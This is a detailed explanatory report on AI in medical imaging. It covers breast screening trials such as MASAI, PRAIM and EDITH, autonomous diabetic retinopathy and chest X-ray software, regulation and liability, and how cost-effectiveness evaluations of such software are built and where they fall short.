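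Gommers and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. The ratio, 0.88, is the source of the claim that the software reduced interval cancers by 12%. ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software, tells American readers on its page *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* (2026) that the software "contributed to a 12% reduction in the rate of interval cancers".

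The trial did not establish that the software reduces interval cancers. It was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one, and the researchers decided in advance to accept a rate of interval cancers up to 20% higher. The confidence interval for the ratio of the rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the software met that standard. To show a reduction, the whole range would have to be below 1. The data are consistent with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

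The 12% reduction is a difference of about 11 cancers, 82 against 93. If the software had no effect, about 41% of such trials would still show a difference at least this large. A trial with MASAI's cancer rates would need about 590,000 women in each group, eleven times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%.

ScreenPoint Medical also mentions 27% fewer aggressive interval cancers, the types that tend to have a worse outlook (43 against 59). A rough confidence interval runs from about half as many to 8% more. Gommers and colleagues rightly present these counts as descriptive. The trial is still valuable because it showed that radiologists did 44% fewer reads and that the rate of interval cancers is unlikely to have risen by more than 18%.

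The improvement in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, was statistically significant. That may seem inconsistent with the result for interval cancers, but it follows from how the researchers calculated it. They divided the cancers found at screening by those cancers plus the interval cancers:

- with software, 338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5%
- without software, 262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Even with 93 interval cancers in both groups, sensitivity with the software would have been 78.4%. So about two-thirds of the improvement in sensitivity comes from finding more cancers at screening, whether or not they would have caused symptoms before the next round. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

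### The German study

PRAIM, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. It was more than four times as large as MASAI but did not assign women at random. Its 119 radiologists used machines from five manufacturers, so its results come from a much wider range of conditions than MASAI's.

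Two radiologists still read every mammogram in the study, so it did not reduce the number of reads. Software from Vara labelled a little over half of the examinations as normal. It also had a "safety net", which alerted a radiologist who had called an examination normal if the software had rated it highly suspicious. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of these alerts, and 204 of these women had cancer. Radiologists also found 20 cancers among examinations that the software had labelled as normal.

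The study's weakness is that radiologists chose, one examination at a time, whether to use the software. If at least one of the two radiologists reading an examination used it, the examination went into the AI group. Some radiologists used the new program to get through the examinations it had labelled as normal, then went back to their old program for the rest, partly because the new one at first could not enlarge all four images at once. This put a larger share of the suspicious examinations in the comparison group, so the researchers had to change their planned analysis.

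They corrected for the problem by giving the most weight to examinations that were about as likely to be read with the software as without it, given the pair of radiologists and the software's label. The correction makes a large difference:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
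| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjusted gain in detection is 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), compared with a raw gain of about 8%. The adjustment also changes the recall rate from clearly higher to slightly lower. The researchers checked their method in several ways, including a test with a sham intervention, where it correctly found almost no effect. The adjusted figures are probably better than the raw ones, but accepting the headline result means trusting a statistical model. MASAI needs no such model, so it should carry more weight on whether software helps. PRAIM is most useful as evidence that the benefit isn't confined to a few Swedish clinics.

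### Overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis means finding a real cancer that would never have caused symptoms. It differs from a false alarm, which ends when further tests show that the woman is healthy. An overdiagnosed woman may have surgery and radiotherapy that cannot help her. Doctors can't tell which women are overdiagnosed, because they treat nearly all the cancers they find and never see what would have happened otherwise. Software that finds more cancers could therefore be saving lives, causing unnecessary treatment, or both.

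A randomised trial can measure overdiagnosis if it continues for long enough. The two groups should start with about the same number of cancers. If the software only finds them earlier, the number diagnosed in the other group will catch up in later years. If the software group's total stays higher, the remaining difference is overdiagnosis.

In MASAI, the software group still had many more cancers than the other group when Gommers and colleagues counted the interval cancers, about 420 compared with 355. Radiologists had found 76 more in the software group at screening, but only 11 fewer had appeared between rounds, and even that difference could be chance. One would expect this if many of the extra cancers were slow-growing. The results so far don't show whether those cancers would otherwise have been found at the next screening, a decade later or never.

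The types of cancer offer some indirect evidence. In situ cancers have not spread beyond where they started, usually a milk duct, and some never will. Grade describes how abnormal the cells look, and low-grade cancers usually grow slowly.

| Cancers found at screening in MASAI | With software | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive, grade I (low) | 100 | 67 |
| Invasive, grade II | 128 | 118 |
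| Invasive, grade III (high) | 35 | 29 |
| In situ in the ducts, grade I (low) | 3 | 3 |
| In situ in the ducts, grade II | 29 | 20 |
| In situ in the ducts, grade III (high) | 32 | 20 |

Hernström and colleagues emphasise that the software did not increase the detection of low-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were also low-grade, and these are among the less dangerous. On the other hand, the software group had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, against 6 in the other group.

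*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), a position paper by an expert panel, takes a more favourable view. The panel sees the extra cancers as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Early detection of dangerous cancers would produce that pattern, but so would overdiagnosis of slow ones. A later fall in advanced cancers would be stronger evidence of benefit. At the first screening, radiologists found 73 cancers at stage 2 or above with the software and 76 without it, so there was no sign of a fall yet, though it is too early to expect one.

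The German results give more cause for concern. After adjustment, detection rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women for in situ cancers and from 4.8 to 5.2 for invasive cancers, though the invasive increase could be due to chance. In situ cancers therefore made up more than half of the gain in PRAIM, compared with 30% in MASAI. The German researchers expect two to three years of follow-up to help show what the extra in situ cases mean for later cancers.

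### The British trial

The UK has started a larger randomised trial called EDITH. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported in February 2025 that the trial would start that April, but recruitment began only in November 2026, at Cambridge University Hospitals. Cambridge is the first of 30 planned sites, according to The New Statesman (Ghana)'s *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026). EDITH has no results yet.

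The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast* (2025), sets out a plan for 660,000 women. Each clinic day is assigned at random to one of three methods:

- Two human readers, as now.
- One human reader, followed by software that looks for cancers the reader missed.
- Software first, then one reader if the risk looks low and two if it looks high. Images with a very high score always go to a further review.

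The first software method replaces the second reader for everyone, as in ScreenTrustCAD, while the other resembles the method used in MASAI. Comparing them in the same clinics should help explain why the two Swedish studies found such different gains. Each site also gets one of several competing products at random, so the results will depend less on any one supplier.

EDITH's researchers will look for at least one extra cancer per 1,000 women and will accept up to two extra recalls per 1,000. British programmes screen about two million women a year, so that would mean 2,000 more cancers found and as many as 4,000 more recalls. The first analysis will not include interval cancers. A full count of these is unlikely before the end of 2031, because recruitment may run until November 2028 and women in the UK are screened every three years.

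The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists. A rough calculation supports this. If British programmes saved 920 reads per 1,000 women, as in MASAI, they would avoid about 1.8 million reads a year. At one minute per read, close to the averages in PRAIM, that is roughly 31,000 hours, or about 19 people working full time. The saving would matter to breast clinics, which depend on a small group of trained readers, but it would do little to reduce the much larger workload of scans and X-rays elsewhere in the hospital.

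### Where one radiologist reads

In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each screening mammogram, so there is no second read to replace. An American clinic that copied MASAI's rule exactly would do more work, because some mammograms would get a second reader. The table leaves out meetings about difficult cases.

| Reads per 1,000 women | Before | After | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two readers, MASAI's rule | 2,000 | 1,079 | 921 |
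| One reader, MASAI's rule | 1,000 | 1,079 | −79 |
| One reader, software only assists | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Two readers, software clears 56.7% | 2,000 | 866 | 1,134 |
| One reader, software clears 56.7% | 1,000 | 433 | 567 |

The last two rows use the share of examinations that Vara's software labelled as normal in PRAIM. Clearing those examinations without a radiologist would save the same proportion of reads in both systems. The German researchers calculated that if their programme had done this, it would still have found 16.7% more cancers than ordinary double reading and recalled 15% fewer women. This was a retrospective calculation from the study's data, and no one was screened this way.

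If a radiologist has to read every image, an American clinic can save time only by making each read faster. In PRAIM, radiologists using the software spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations it had labelled normal and 67 seconds on the others. If every read would have taken 67 seconds without the software, the software saved about a quarter of reading time. The true saving is probably smaller, because normal mammograms are quicker to read anyway. The researchers could not time the comparison group, so they can't say how much smaller.

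Single readers may still find more cancers with software. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) reports on the AI-STREAM study in South Korea, where one radiologist reads each mammogram. Radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with software and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in recalls. Because the software saves little labour in a clinic with one reader, the clinic would buy it mainly for better detection and would have to recover the price from insurers or patients.

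### The Singapore model

*Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* compares the costs and benefits of using two radiologists, one radiologist with software, and software alone. A radiologist settles any disagreement between the reader and the software. The researchers simulated 10,000 women for 50 years, starting at age 50. Singapore invites women for screening every two years until they are 69, and the researchers assumed that 40% attend.

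| Totals for 10,000 women | Two radiologists | One radiologist and software | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers | 144 | 131 | 85 |
| False alarms | 1,761 | 1,225 | 4,097 |
| Cost (million Singapore dollars) | 19.18 | 18.86 | 20.53 |
| QALYs compared with two radiologists | – | +15.9 | +72.0 |

Replacing one radiologist with software saves about 316,000 Singapore dollars and improves health slightly, by 15.9 QALYs, or about 14 hours of full health for each woman in the model. Using software alone improves health more. It catches 29 more cancers at screening than two radiologists do, with about 80 extra false alarms for each additional cancer caught. Misses fall by more than 29 because the same cancer can be counted as missed at more than one screening.

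The researchers recommend keeping a radiologist, but their figures support this less clearly than their conclusion suggests. They estimate that software alone costs about 18,700 Singapore dollars per QALY compared with two radiologists, an option that is both more expensive and less effective than one radiologist with software. The relevant comparison is between software alone and one radiologist with software. Removing that radiologist costs an extra 1.67 million dollars and gains 56 QALYs, or about 29,700 dollars per QALY. This is below the 50,000 dollars that the researchers treat as good value, so by that standard software alone is the better choice in their model. The case for keeping the radiologist therefore depends on factors the model leaves out, such as the distress caused by false alarms, legal responsibility and whether women would accept software alone.

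The results also depend heavily on the assumed accuracy. In the model, specificity is 96.8% for one radiologist with software and 95.4% for two radiologists, based on earlier validation studies. In MASAI, specificity did not change. When the researchers varied the specificity of assisted reading by 10% in either direction, the result ranged from a saving to an extra cost.

Whether the software saves money depends largely on how many radiologists read each mammogram. A mammogram costs 110 Singapore dollars with two radiologists and 97.50 when software replaces one of them. The software costs 5 dollars, so a radiologist's read must cost 17.50. In a programme with two readers, the software therefore saves 12.50 dollars per mammogram. In a programme with one, it adds a 5-dollar fee and must save at least 29% of the radiologist's time to cover it. The generous estimate from PRAIM is a quarter.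 The fee excludes the cost of connecting the software to hospital systems and training staff.

The models the Singapore team cites for other countries differ widely. In the Swedish model by Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), using software instead of a second reader for low-risk women saved €59,320 and gained 10.8 QALYs per 1,000 women, nearly seven times the gain per woman in Singapore. In an American model, adding software to three-dimensional mammography raised lifetime costs by $936,000 and gained 3.1 QALYs per 1,000 women, or about $303,000 per QALY. The Singapore team attributes the higher cost to false alarms, overdiagnosis and later treatment.

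## Software that reads without a specialist

In the breast screening trials, at least one radiologist still looked at every mammogram. Autonomous reading software issues a result without a specialist seeing the image. A clinic can use it safely only if the software is limited to a narrow question, has a safe default when it can't produce a result, and rejects images that are too poor to read. Someone also has to be liable when the result is wrong.

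Software that reads images without a specialist has to answer a narrow question, because nobody will notice anything else in the image. In screening, the safe default is usually to refer the patient. A needless referral means an extra trip for the patient and takes up an appointment at the clinic, while a wrong all-clear can leave a disease untreated until the next screening.

The software needs a separate check for poor images because a network returns a probability for any picture, even one too blurred to show the disease. Studies often leave unreadable images out of their results, and *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review in which about 30 studies had done so.

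### From camera to referral

Screening for diabetic retinopathy, the retinal damage that diabetes causes, meets these conditions unusually well. The first system to do it autonomously in the United States was IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore. A visit goes like this:

1. A member of the clinic's staff photographs each retina twice, once centred on the macula, which provides sharp central vision, and once on the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye.
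2. Within seconds, the software checks that the photographs show the right area and are sharp and well exposed. If they aren't, the operator takes them again. If several attempts fail, the software recommends drops to widen the pupils.
3. Separate detectors look for tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another program combines their outputs into one result for the patient.
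4. If the software detects more than mild retinopathy, the clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist. If it doesn't, the patient comes back in a year. If the photographs are still too poor, the patient needs a specialist's examination anyway.

Johns Hopkins primary care clinics that use autonomous software to screen for diabetic retinopathy refer patients after a positive or a non-diagnostic result (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care*). The software sends its result straight to the patient's health record (*Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*). A newer version uses a cheaper handheld camera and needs only one photograph per eye, though it captures less of the retina. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes its trial, which the manufacturer funded.

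### The trial behind the first authorisation

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR at ten American primary care sites. Abràmoff founded the company that makes it. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy, and the researchers could fully analyse results from 819 of them.

The clinics' own staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Expert photographers took a second set, which covered more than twice as much of the retina, and a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded that set. This was a tougher test than Google's 2016 study, in which ophthalmologists judged the same photographs as the network.

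| | More than mild retinopathy | None or mild | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software positive | 173 | 65 | 238 |
| Software negative | 25 | 556 | 581 |
| Total | 198 | 621 | 819 |

After a statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2%, against a target of 85%, and specificity was 90.7%, against a target of 82.5%. The researchers had discussed these targets with the FDA. The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target. An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity in a laboratory test, where the experts saw only the photographs given to the software.

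About one in 23 of the software's all-clears was wrong. Most of the patients it missed had moderate disease, and it flagged all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, in which fragile new blood vessels grow. Ophthalmologists also miss many cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly detected 33%, 34% and 73% of cases, as defined by the same grading scale.

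The number of cases clinics catch also depends on what they do when the software rejects a photograph. In the trial, the software rejected the photographs of another 33 people, 10 of whom had more than mild retinopathy. Clinics would catch 183 of the 208 people with more than mild retinopathy (88%) if they referred everyone whose photographs were rejected, but 173 (83%) if they treated a rejection as an all-clear.

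The software was also designed to detect only diabetic damage, so it could miss signs of other diseases. Eleven people had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and it flagged only five of them. A patient who is told that the eye test was clear may not realise that it tested for only one disease.

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 for adults aged 22 or over with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine.

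### Eye screening in routine use

The largest recent test used images from ordinary appointments in London. For *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues invited 25 manufacturers to submit their software, and eight took part. The researchers ran all eight systems on 1.2 million photographs from 202,886 screening appointments in 2021 and 2022, then compared the results with the final human grades, which the manufacturers never saw.

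| | Lowest of the eight | Highest of the eight |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for disease that needs referral | 83.7% | 98.7% |
| Sensitivity for proliferative retinopathy | 95.8% | 99.5% |
| False alarms among people with no retinopathy | 4.3% | 61.4% |

Human graders taking the first look found 96.4% of active proliferative cases, so the software was about as good at finding the most dangerous disease. The products differed far more in their false-alarm rates. In some products, these rates also varied widely between groups of patients, by up to 44 percentage points.

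The trade magazine Retinal Physician calculated that, of the 2.2 million people England screens each year, the best product would take 1.7 million out of the human graders' queue and the worst only 572,000. All eight products had, or were seeking, the same class of European certificate, so a buyer could not have used the certificate to tell them apart.

This test used stored images and did not affect anyone's care. In live use, staff must also take a good photograph. Retinal Physician describes a Thai study in which software matched retina specialists but rejected between 8% and 39% of images, partly because of poor lighting. At the 39% rate, a clinic that refers every patient with a rejected image would send nearly 400 in every 1,000 patients to a specialist, whether or not they had the disease. Referring these patients is a safe default, but it is affordable only if rejections are rare.

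Other clinics have had fewer rejections. *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta, 2026) describes a primary care programme in which 93.6% of screenings succeeded and only 1.56% required pupil-dilating drops. The clinics referred 27.2% of patients to ophthalmology. The cost per diagnosed case was about 52% lower than with referral by a doctor, mostly because patients and their carers spent less.

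### Partial and full automation in Singapore

In 2020 Xie and colleagues directly compared the costs of partial and full automation by modelling three ways of running Singapore's national eye screening programme. People could grade every photograph, software could grade them all and pass the positives to a human grader, or software could grade them all and send the positives straight to a specialist. *Artificial intelligence for telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening* (Nakayama, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) gives the costs, and *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Leigh, Drinkwater and colleagues, 2025) gives the accuracy figures.

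| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cost per patient per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human graders | 89.9% | 99.2% | $77 |
| Software, then a human for positives | 89.9% | 99.6% | $62 |
| Software alone | 89.9% | 81.8% | $66 |

Replacing the human graders with software saves $11 per patient, and having a grader check the software's positive results saves another $4. The check saves more than it costs because the software raises so many false alarms. The cost estimates cover each patient until someone has confirmed or ruled out the disease, so they include needless specialist visits.

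Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have disease that needs referral. The software flags 90 of them and 164 of the 900 others. Working alone, it sends all 254 to a specialist. In the mixed model, a grader first looks at those 254 patients' photographs and passes on the 90 real cases and about 4 false alarms. The grader checks about a quarter of all the photographs, and specialists see about 160 fewer people who don't need them.

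Partial automation is cheapest here because of the software's errors, not the cost of building better software. The same is true in Ahsen and colleagues' model of breast screening.

Xie and colleagues assumed that all three methods find the same share of disease, and therefore that a grader checking the positives never dismisses a real case. They counted costs for one year and left out treatment and blindness. These choices simplify the comparison, but a $4 gap could easily disappear under different assumptions. Leigh and colleagues note that researchers on the Xie study had a conflict of interest over patents.

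### What better software does to the ranking

Nakayama and colleagues report that the specificity of the fully automated system affected the cost gap more than anything else. For example, if a human check cost $10 and a needless specialist visit cost $40 (both invented prices), the gap at the software's actual specificity would be close to $4.

| Specificity of the software | Software alone | Software, then a human for positives |
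|---|---|---|
| 81.8% | $6.55 | $2.68 |
| 95% | $1.80 | $1.39 |
| 98% | $0.72 | $1.09 |

The table shows the cost of human checks and needless visits per patient screened. Better software raises fewer false alarms for a grader to catch, but the grader still has to check all the real cases, so software alone becomes cheaper when specificity passes about 96.6%.

A much fuller model of screening in China puts the crossover close to the one in the invented example, partly by luck. In *WHAT IS THE ROLE OF HUMANS IN A WORLD OF ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE*, presented in September 2026, Wang, Han and colleagues compared nine strategies over patients' lifetimes. In the best one, software and a human graded every patient independently, and a second human settled disagreements. Software alone became cost-effective if its specificity rose above 96.9%.

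Most of the products in these studies fall short of that level. IDx-DR's specificity in its trial was 90.7%. In London, the product that flagged the fewest patients flagged 23% of them, but only 12.2% needed referral, so its specificity for referral was at most about 88%. The London products were flagging any retinopathy for a human to check. A manufacturer could raise the threshold for autonomous use, but the product would then miss more disease.

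At least one newer result is above the crossover. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Real-Life Advantages of the MONA.health Artificial Intelligence Software*, published in March 2026, reports a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 99.81% for disease that needs referral. With results like these in ordinary clinics, software alone would be the cheapest option in the example above. But one experienced eye nurse took all the photographs, so the study provides little evidence of how accurate the software would be when busy clinic staff take them.

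Higher specificity doesn't always make software more cost-effective. *Economic evaluation for medical artificial intelligence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that the most cost-effective setting for China had a sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity of only 80.3%. It beat the most accurate setting, which had a sensitivity of 93.3% and a specificity of 87.7%, because the model covered 30 years and preventing blindness was worth many extra appointments. A one-year model like Singapore's can't include that long-term benefit.

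Wages and patient volume also affect whether software is cost-effective. In a Shanghai study that Leigh and colleagues reviewed, screening cost $9.60 with software and $10.10 with a human reading remotely, but the researchers concluded that software was not cost-effective. Human grading there was cheap, and they assumed it was perfect. Ahmed, Abramoff and Lehmann (2026), in *Five-year cost-effectiveness of AI for adult diabetic eye exams*, considered a small American primary care network willing to spend $400 per patient over five years. They preferred remote human reading at sites with up to 2,282 patients and software at larger ones, with a handheld camera in both cases.

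Health services have adopted the mixed model more slowly than its costs would suggest. In 2025, Colin Tan, a doctor involved in Singapore's programme, said that people still graded all the images there but that the programme planned to switch to the mixed model, according to ADA Meeting News' *Specialists explain how to maximize impact of AI-enabled diabetes-related retinopathy screening*. Retinal Physician's 2026 review describes the software as already deployed nationally. Scotland has used a simpler, rule-based program since 2011, while the rest of the UK relies on human graders, according to a 2025 paper by Dunbar, Halligan and colleagues.

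### Clearing normal chest X-rays

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a European certificate for ChestLink, software that reports some chest X-rays without a radiologist. It does this only when it classifies the image as normal with high confidence, and radiologists read all the others.

To classify an X-ray as normal, the software must rule out a hundred or more possible findings. But little is lost when its confidence is low, because the X-ray stays in the radiologist's queue, where it would have been anyway. A developer can therefore set a very high confidence threshold, although the software will then clear few images.

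*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Three chest radiologists judged 1,100 of the images abnormal and 429 normal. The software cleared 120 of the normal images (28%) and 10 of the abnormal ones, one of which had a critical finding. Its sensitivity for abnormal images was therefore 99.1%.

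Even with that sensitivity, one in 13 of the cleared X-rays was abnormal. The rate was high because these were mostly older hospital patients, and 72% of them had abnormal X-rays. If 80% of the X-rays were normal, the same software would clear about 23% of all X-rays, and only about one in 125 of those cleared would be abnormal. Autonomous clearing is therefore safer and saves more work among healthier patients, such as those sent by their GPs for a routine X-ray.

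The same team later tested another product on 1,961 patients at three thresholds. In this study, "remarkable" means that the X-ray showed something a report should mention.

| Sensitivity | Share of unremarkable X-rays cleared | Share of all X-rays cleared | Remarkable X-rays among those cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 24.5% | 9% | about 1 in 180 |
| 99.0% | 47.1% | 18% | about 12 in 356 |
| 98.0% | 52.7% | 21% | about 25 in 410 |

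The second threshold clears twice as many X-rays as the first, but the third clears only about 54 more than the second and doubles the misses, so the second is a better choice than the third. Langlotz's assumption that radiologists could stop reading 40% of plain X-rays looks optimistic for a hospital like these. To reach 40% at the second threshold, about 85% of X-rays would have to be unremarkable.

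The saving in time is smaller again, because a normal X-ray is usually the quickest to read. If software clears a share *c* of the images, and each of those takes a fraction *q* of the time that the others take, the share of reading time saved is

*cq* ÷ (*cq* + 1 − *c*)

| Share of X-rays cleared | Time saved if all take equally long | If cleared ones take half as long | If they take a third as long |
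|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% (ChestLink in Denmark) | 8.5% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| 18% (second product, middle threshold) | 18% | 10% | 7% |
| 40% (Langlotz's assumption) | 40% | 25% | 18% |

In the Danish hospitals, a radiologist who spends two hours a day on chest X-rays might save four to five minutes. The same effect applies to mammograms. At the reading times in the German study, clearing the 56.7% of examinations that the software labelled normal would save about 43% of reading time, which is still a lot. The remaining work would also be harder, since it would include only images that the software could not label normal.

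### What regulators allow

The FDA authorises each product for a stated purpose and group of patients. Three eye screening systems may issue results in the United States without a clinician reading the image: LumineticsCore, EyeArt and AEYE-DS. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports the trials of AEYE-DS, which covered more than 1,200 patients. Several of the researchers work for the system's manufacturer.

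The American chest X-ray products that Imaging Technology News covered in 2026 still leave a radiologist responsible for the read.

In Europe, private organisations called notified bodies certify medical software, which manufacturers can then sell across the EU. Scrutiny increases with the harm a wrong result could do. ChestLink is in class IIb, one step above the eye screening products in the London study, which are in class IIa. Hospitals can buy certified software, but a national screening programme still decides whether to remove its human readers.

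In October 2025 Harrison.ai, which makes chest X-ray software, petitioned the FDA to exempt four types of radiology software from review before sale, under certain conditions. The four types included software that triages scans, detects abnormalities or helps to diagnose them. The exemption would have let a manufacturer with an earlier clearance launch new products of the same type and manage the risks through its own monitoring plan. The FDA received more than 45 comments and refused the petition on 1 April 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*.

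Most of the comments opposed the petition. The Radiological Society of North America objected that it would let new products, not just updates to old ones, into clinics without review. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the FDA found an earlier clearance to be poor evidence that a company's next product would work. Over several years, the agency had put every application under one product code on hold, each time partly because of problems with performance tests or results. Many of the applicants already had a similar product on the market.

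All four types of software in the petition assist a radiologist, so it would not have legalised autonomous reading. But one of the FDA's arguments applies even more strongly to autonomous reading. Harrison.ai had argued that radiologists would readily notice if the software's performance changed. The FDA replied that the true diagnosis is often unknown when the radiologist sees the output. With a suspicious mammogram, for example, a doctor may need a biopsy to tell a correct alarm from a false one. If no radiologist sees the image, a clinic can discover misses only through follow-up or by having people check a sample of the images the software cleared.

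The existing process was not especially slow for Harrison.ai itself. The FDA (2026) took about three months to clear one of its triage products, from receiving the company's application on 28 November 2025 to clearing it on 3 March 2026. The company had already spent time and money preparing the evidence.

### Who is liable

When a radiologist signs a report, a patient harmed by a mistake knows whose judgement to challenge. With autonomous software, responsibility could lie with the manufacturer, the clinic that bought it or the doctor who ordered the test. The maker of IDx-DR accepted liability in its contracts, an approach that *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls innovative but exceptional.

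Such a contract settles whether the company or the clinic pays. It doesn't stop a patient from suing the clinic, and it may not help a clinic that used the software on people it wasn't authorised for or ignored a warning about image quality. It also adds the cost of errors to the price of the software, since the manufacturer has to cover expected claims from its fees.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make manufacturers easier to sue. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and explicitly counts software as a product. A patient will have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Proving a defect may still be difficult when software misses a disease, because a product with a published sensitivity of 99% will miss one case in a hundred even when it works as designed.

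## What cost-effectiveness studies count and what they leave out

A health service deciding whether to buy diagnostic software needs to know whether the money would do more good elsewhere. Health economists try to answer this with an economic evaluation, which compares the costs and health effects of different ways of caring for the same patients. Most published evaluations of medical AI favour the software, but many leave out a large part of its cost.

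### How an evaluation is built

Evaluators first choose a comparator, the care patients would get without the software. For a British mammogram this is two human readers, and for an American one it is usually a single radiologist. They then need the sensitivity and specificity of each option, which determine how many people are diagnosed early, diagnosed late or wrongly suspected of having the disease. Few trials last long enough to show differences in survival, so evaluators use a model to estimate them.

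The most common type is a Markov model, which sorts a group of patients into health states and moves a fixed share of them between states each year. Suppose doctors find a disease at an early stage in 1,000 people. Each year, 20% of those in the early stage move to the advanced stage, and 25% of those in the advanced stage die. A year in the early stage counts as 0.8 QALYs and a year in the advanced stage as 0.5.

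| Year | Early stage | Advanced stage | Dead | QALYs that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| 2 | 800 | 200 | 0 | 740 |
| 3 | 640 | 310 | 50 | 667 |

If the model runs until everyone has died, and nobody dies of anything but the disease, people whose disease is found early get 6 QALYs each. People whose disease is already advanced when doctors find it get 2, so finding it early adds 4 QALYs. If software finds one more early case for every 4,000 people screened, the gain is 4 ÷ 4,000 = 0.001 QALYs per person screened, or about nine hours of full health.

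Suppose the software also adds €30 per person to the cost of screening. The ICER is then €30 ÷ 0.001, or €30,000 per QALY. NICE's threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 is about €29,000 to €40,000 at €1.15 to the pound, so the software could be accepted. But if it leads to follow-up tests that cost an average of €12 per person screened, the extra cost is €42 and the ICER is €42,000 per QALY. An evaluator who left out those tests would have recommended software that is too expensive by NICE's standard.

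Leaving out a cost lowers the ICER by that cost divided by the QALY gain. With an average gain of 0.001 QALYs per person, each euro left out per person makes the software look €1,000 per QALY cheaper than it is. Screening software usually produces a very small average gain because most people screened are healthy, so leaving out even a small cost can change the decision.

The result is just as sensitive to the health gain. If the software finds half as many extra cases in ordinary clinics as it did in the study, the original ICER doubles to €60,000. Evaluators also discount future costs and health, by 3.5% a year under NICE's rules. In this example, discounting would reduce the value of early detection to about 3.3 QALYs and raise the original ICER to about €37,000.

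### The NHS breast screening model

Harry Hill and Cristina Roadevin's *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* applies these steps to breast screening in England. They simulated 100,000 individual women from the age of 50 instead of using a Markov model. Each woman has her own attendance record and, if she gets cancer, her own age of onset. Her history can therefore affect what happens to her next, which a simple Markov model doesn't allow. They took the software's effect on accuracy from the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study and applied it to British figures.

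| Compared with two human readers | Cost per woman invited | QALYs per woman invited | Cancer deaths per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader and software | −£31 | +0.00019 | −39 |
| Software alone | −£160 | +0.00009 | −10 |
| Two readers and software | +£73 | +0.00023 | −54 |

Adding software to two readers costs £317,423 per QALY, above any threshold NICE uses. The other two options cost less than current practice and slightly improve health, so economists say they dominate it.

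The result also depends on the comparator. Compared with software alone, keeping one human reader costs £128 more per woman and gains about 0.0001 QALYs, or roughly £1.3 million per QALY, so on these figures the NHS should remove both readers.

That conclusion depends almost entirely on the saving. The confidence interval for the health effect of software alone runs from a loss of 0.00077 QALYs to a gain of 0.00094, so it might do slight harm. But at £20,000 per QALY, even the largest loss is worth only about £15 per woman, much less than the £160 saved. This is why Hill and Roadevin put the probability that software alone is the most cost-effective option at 100%. They calculated that probability by running the model 2,000 times with different input values, so it doesn't account for any cost or harm that the model leaves out.

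One such harm is extra overdiagnosis. The model assumes that cancers found with software are at the same stages as those found by current screening, and so are equally likely to be harmless. In the MASAI trial, most of the extra invasive cancers found with software were low-grade, so this assumption may favour the software.

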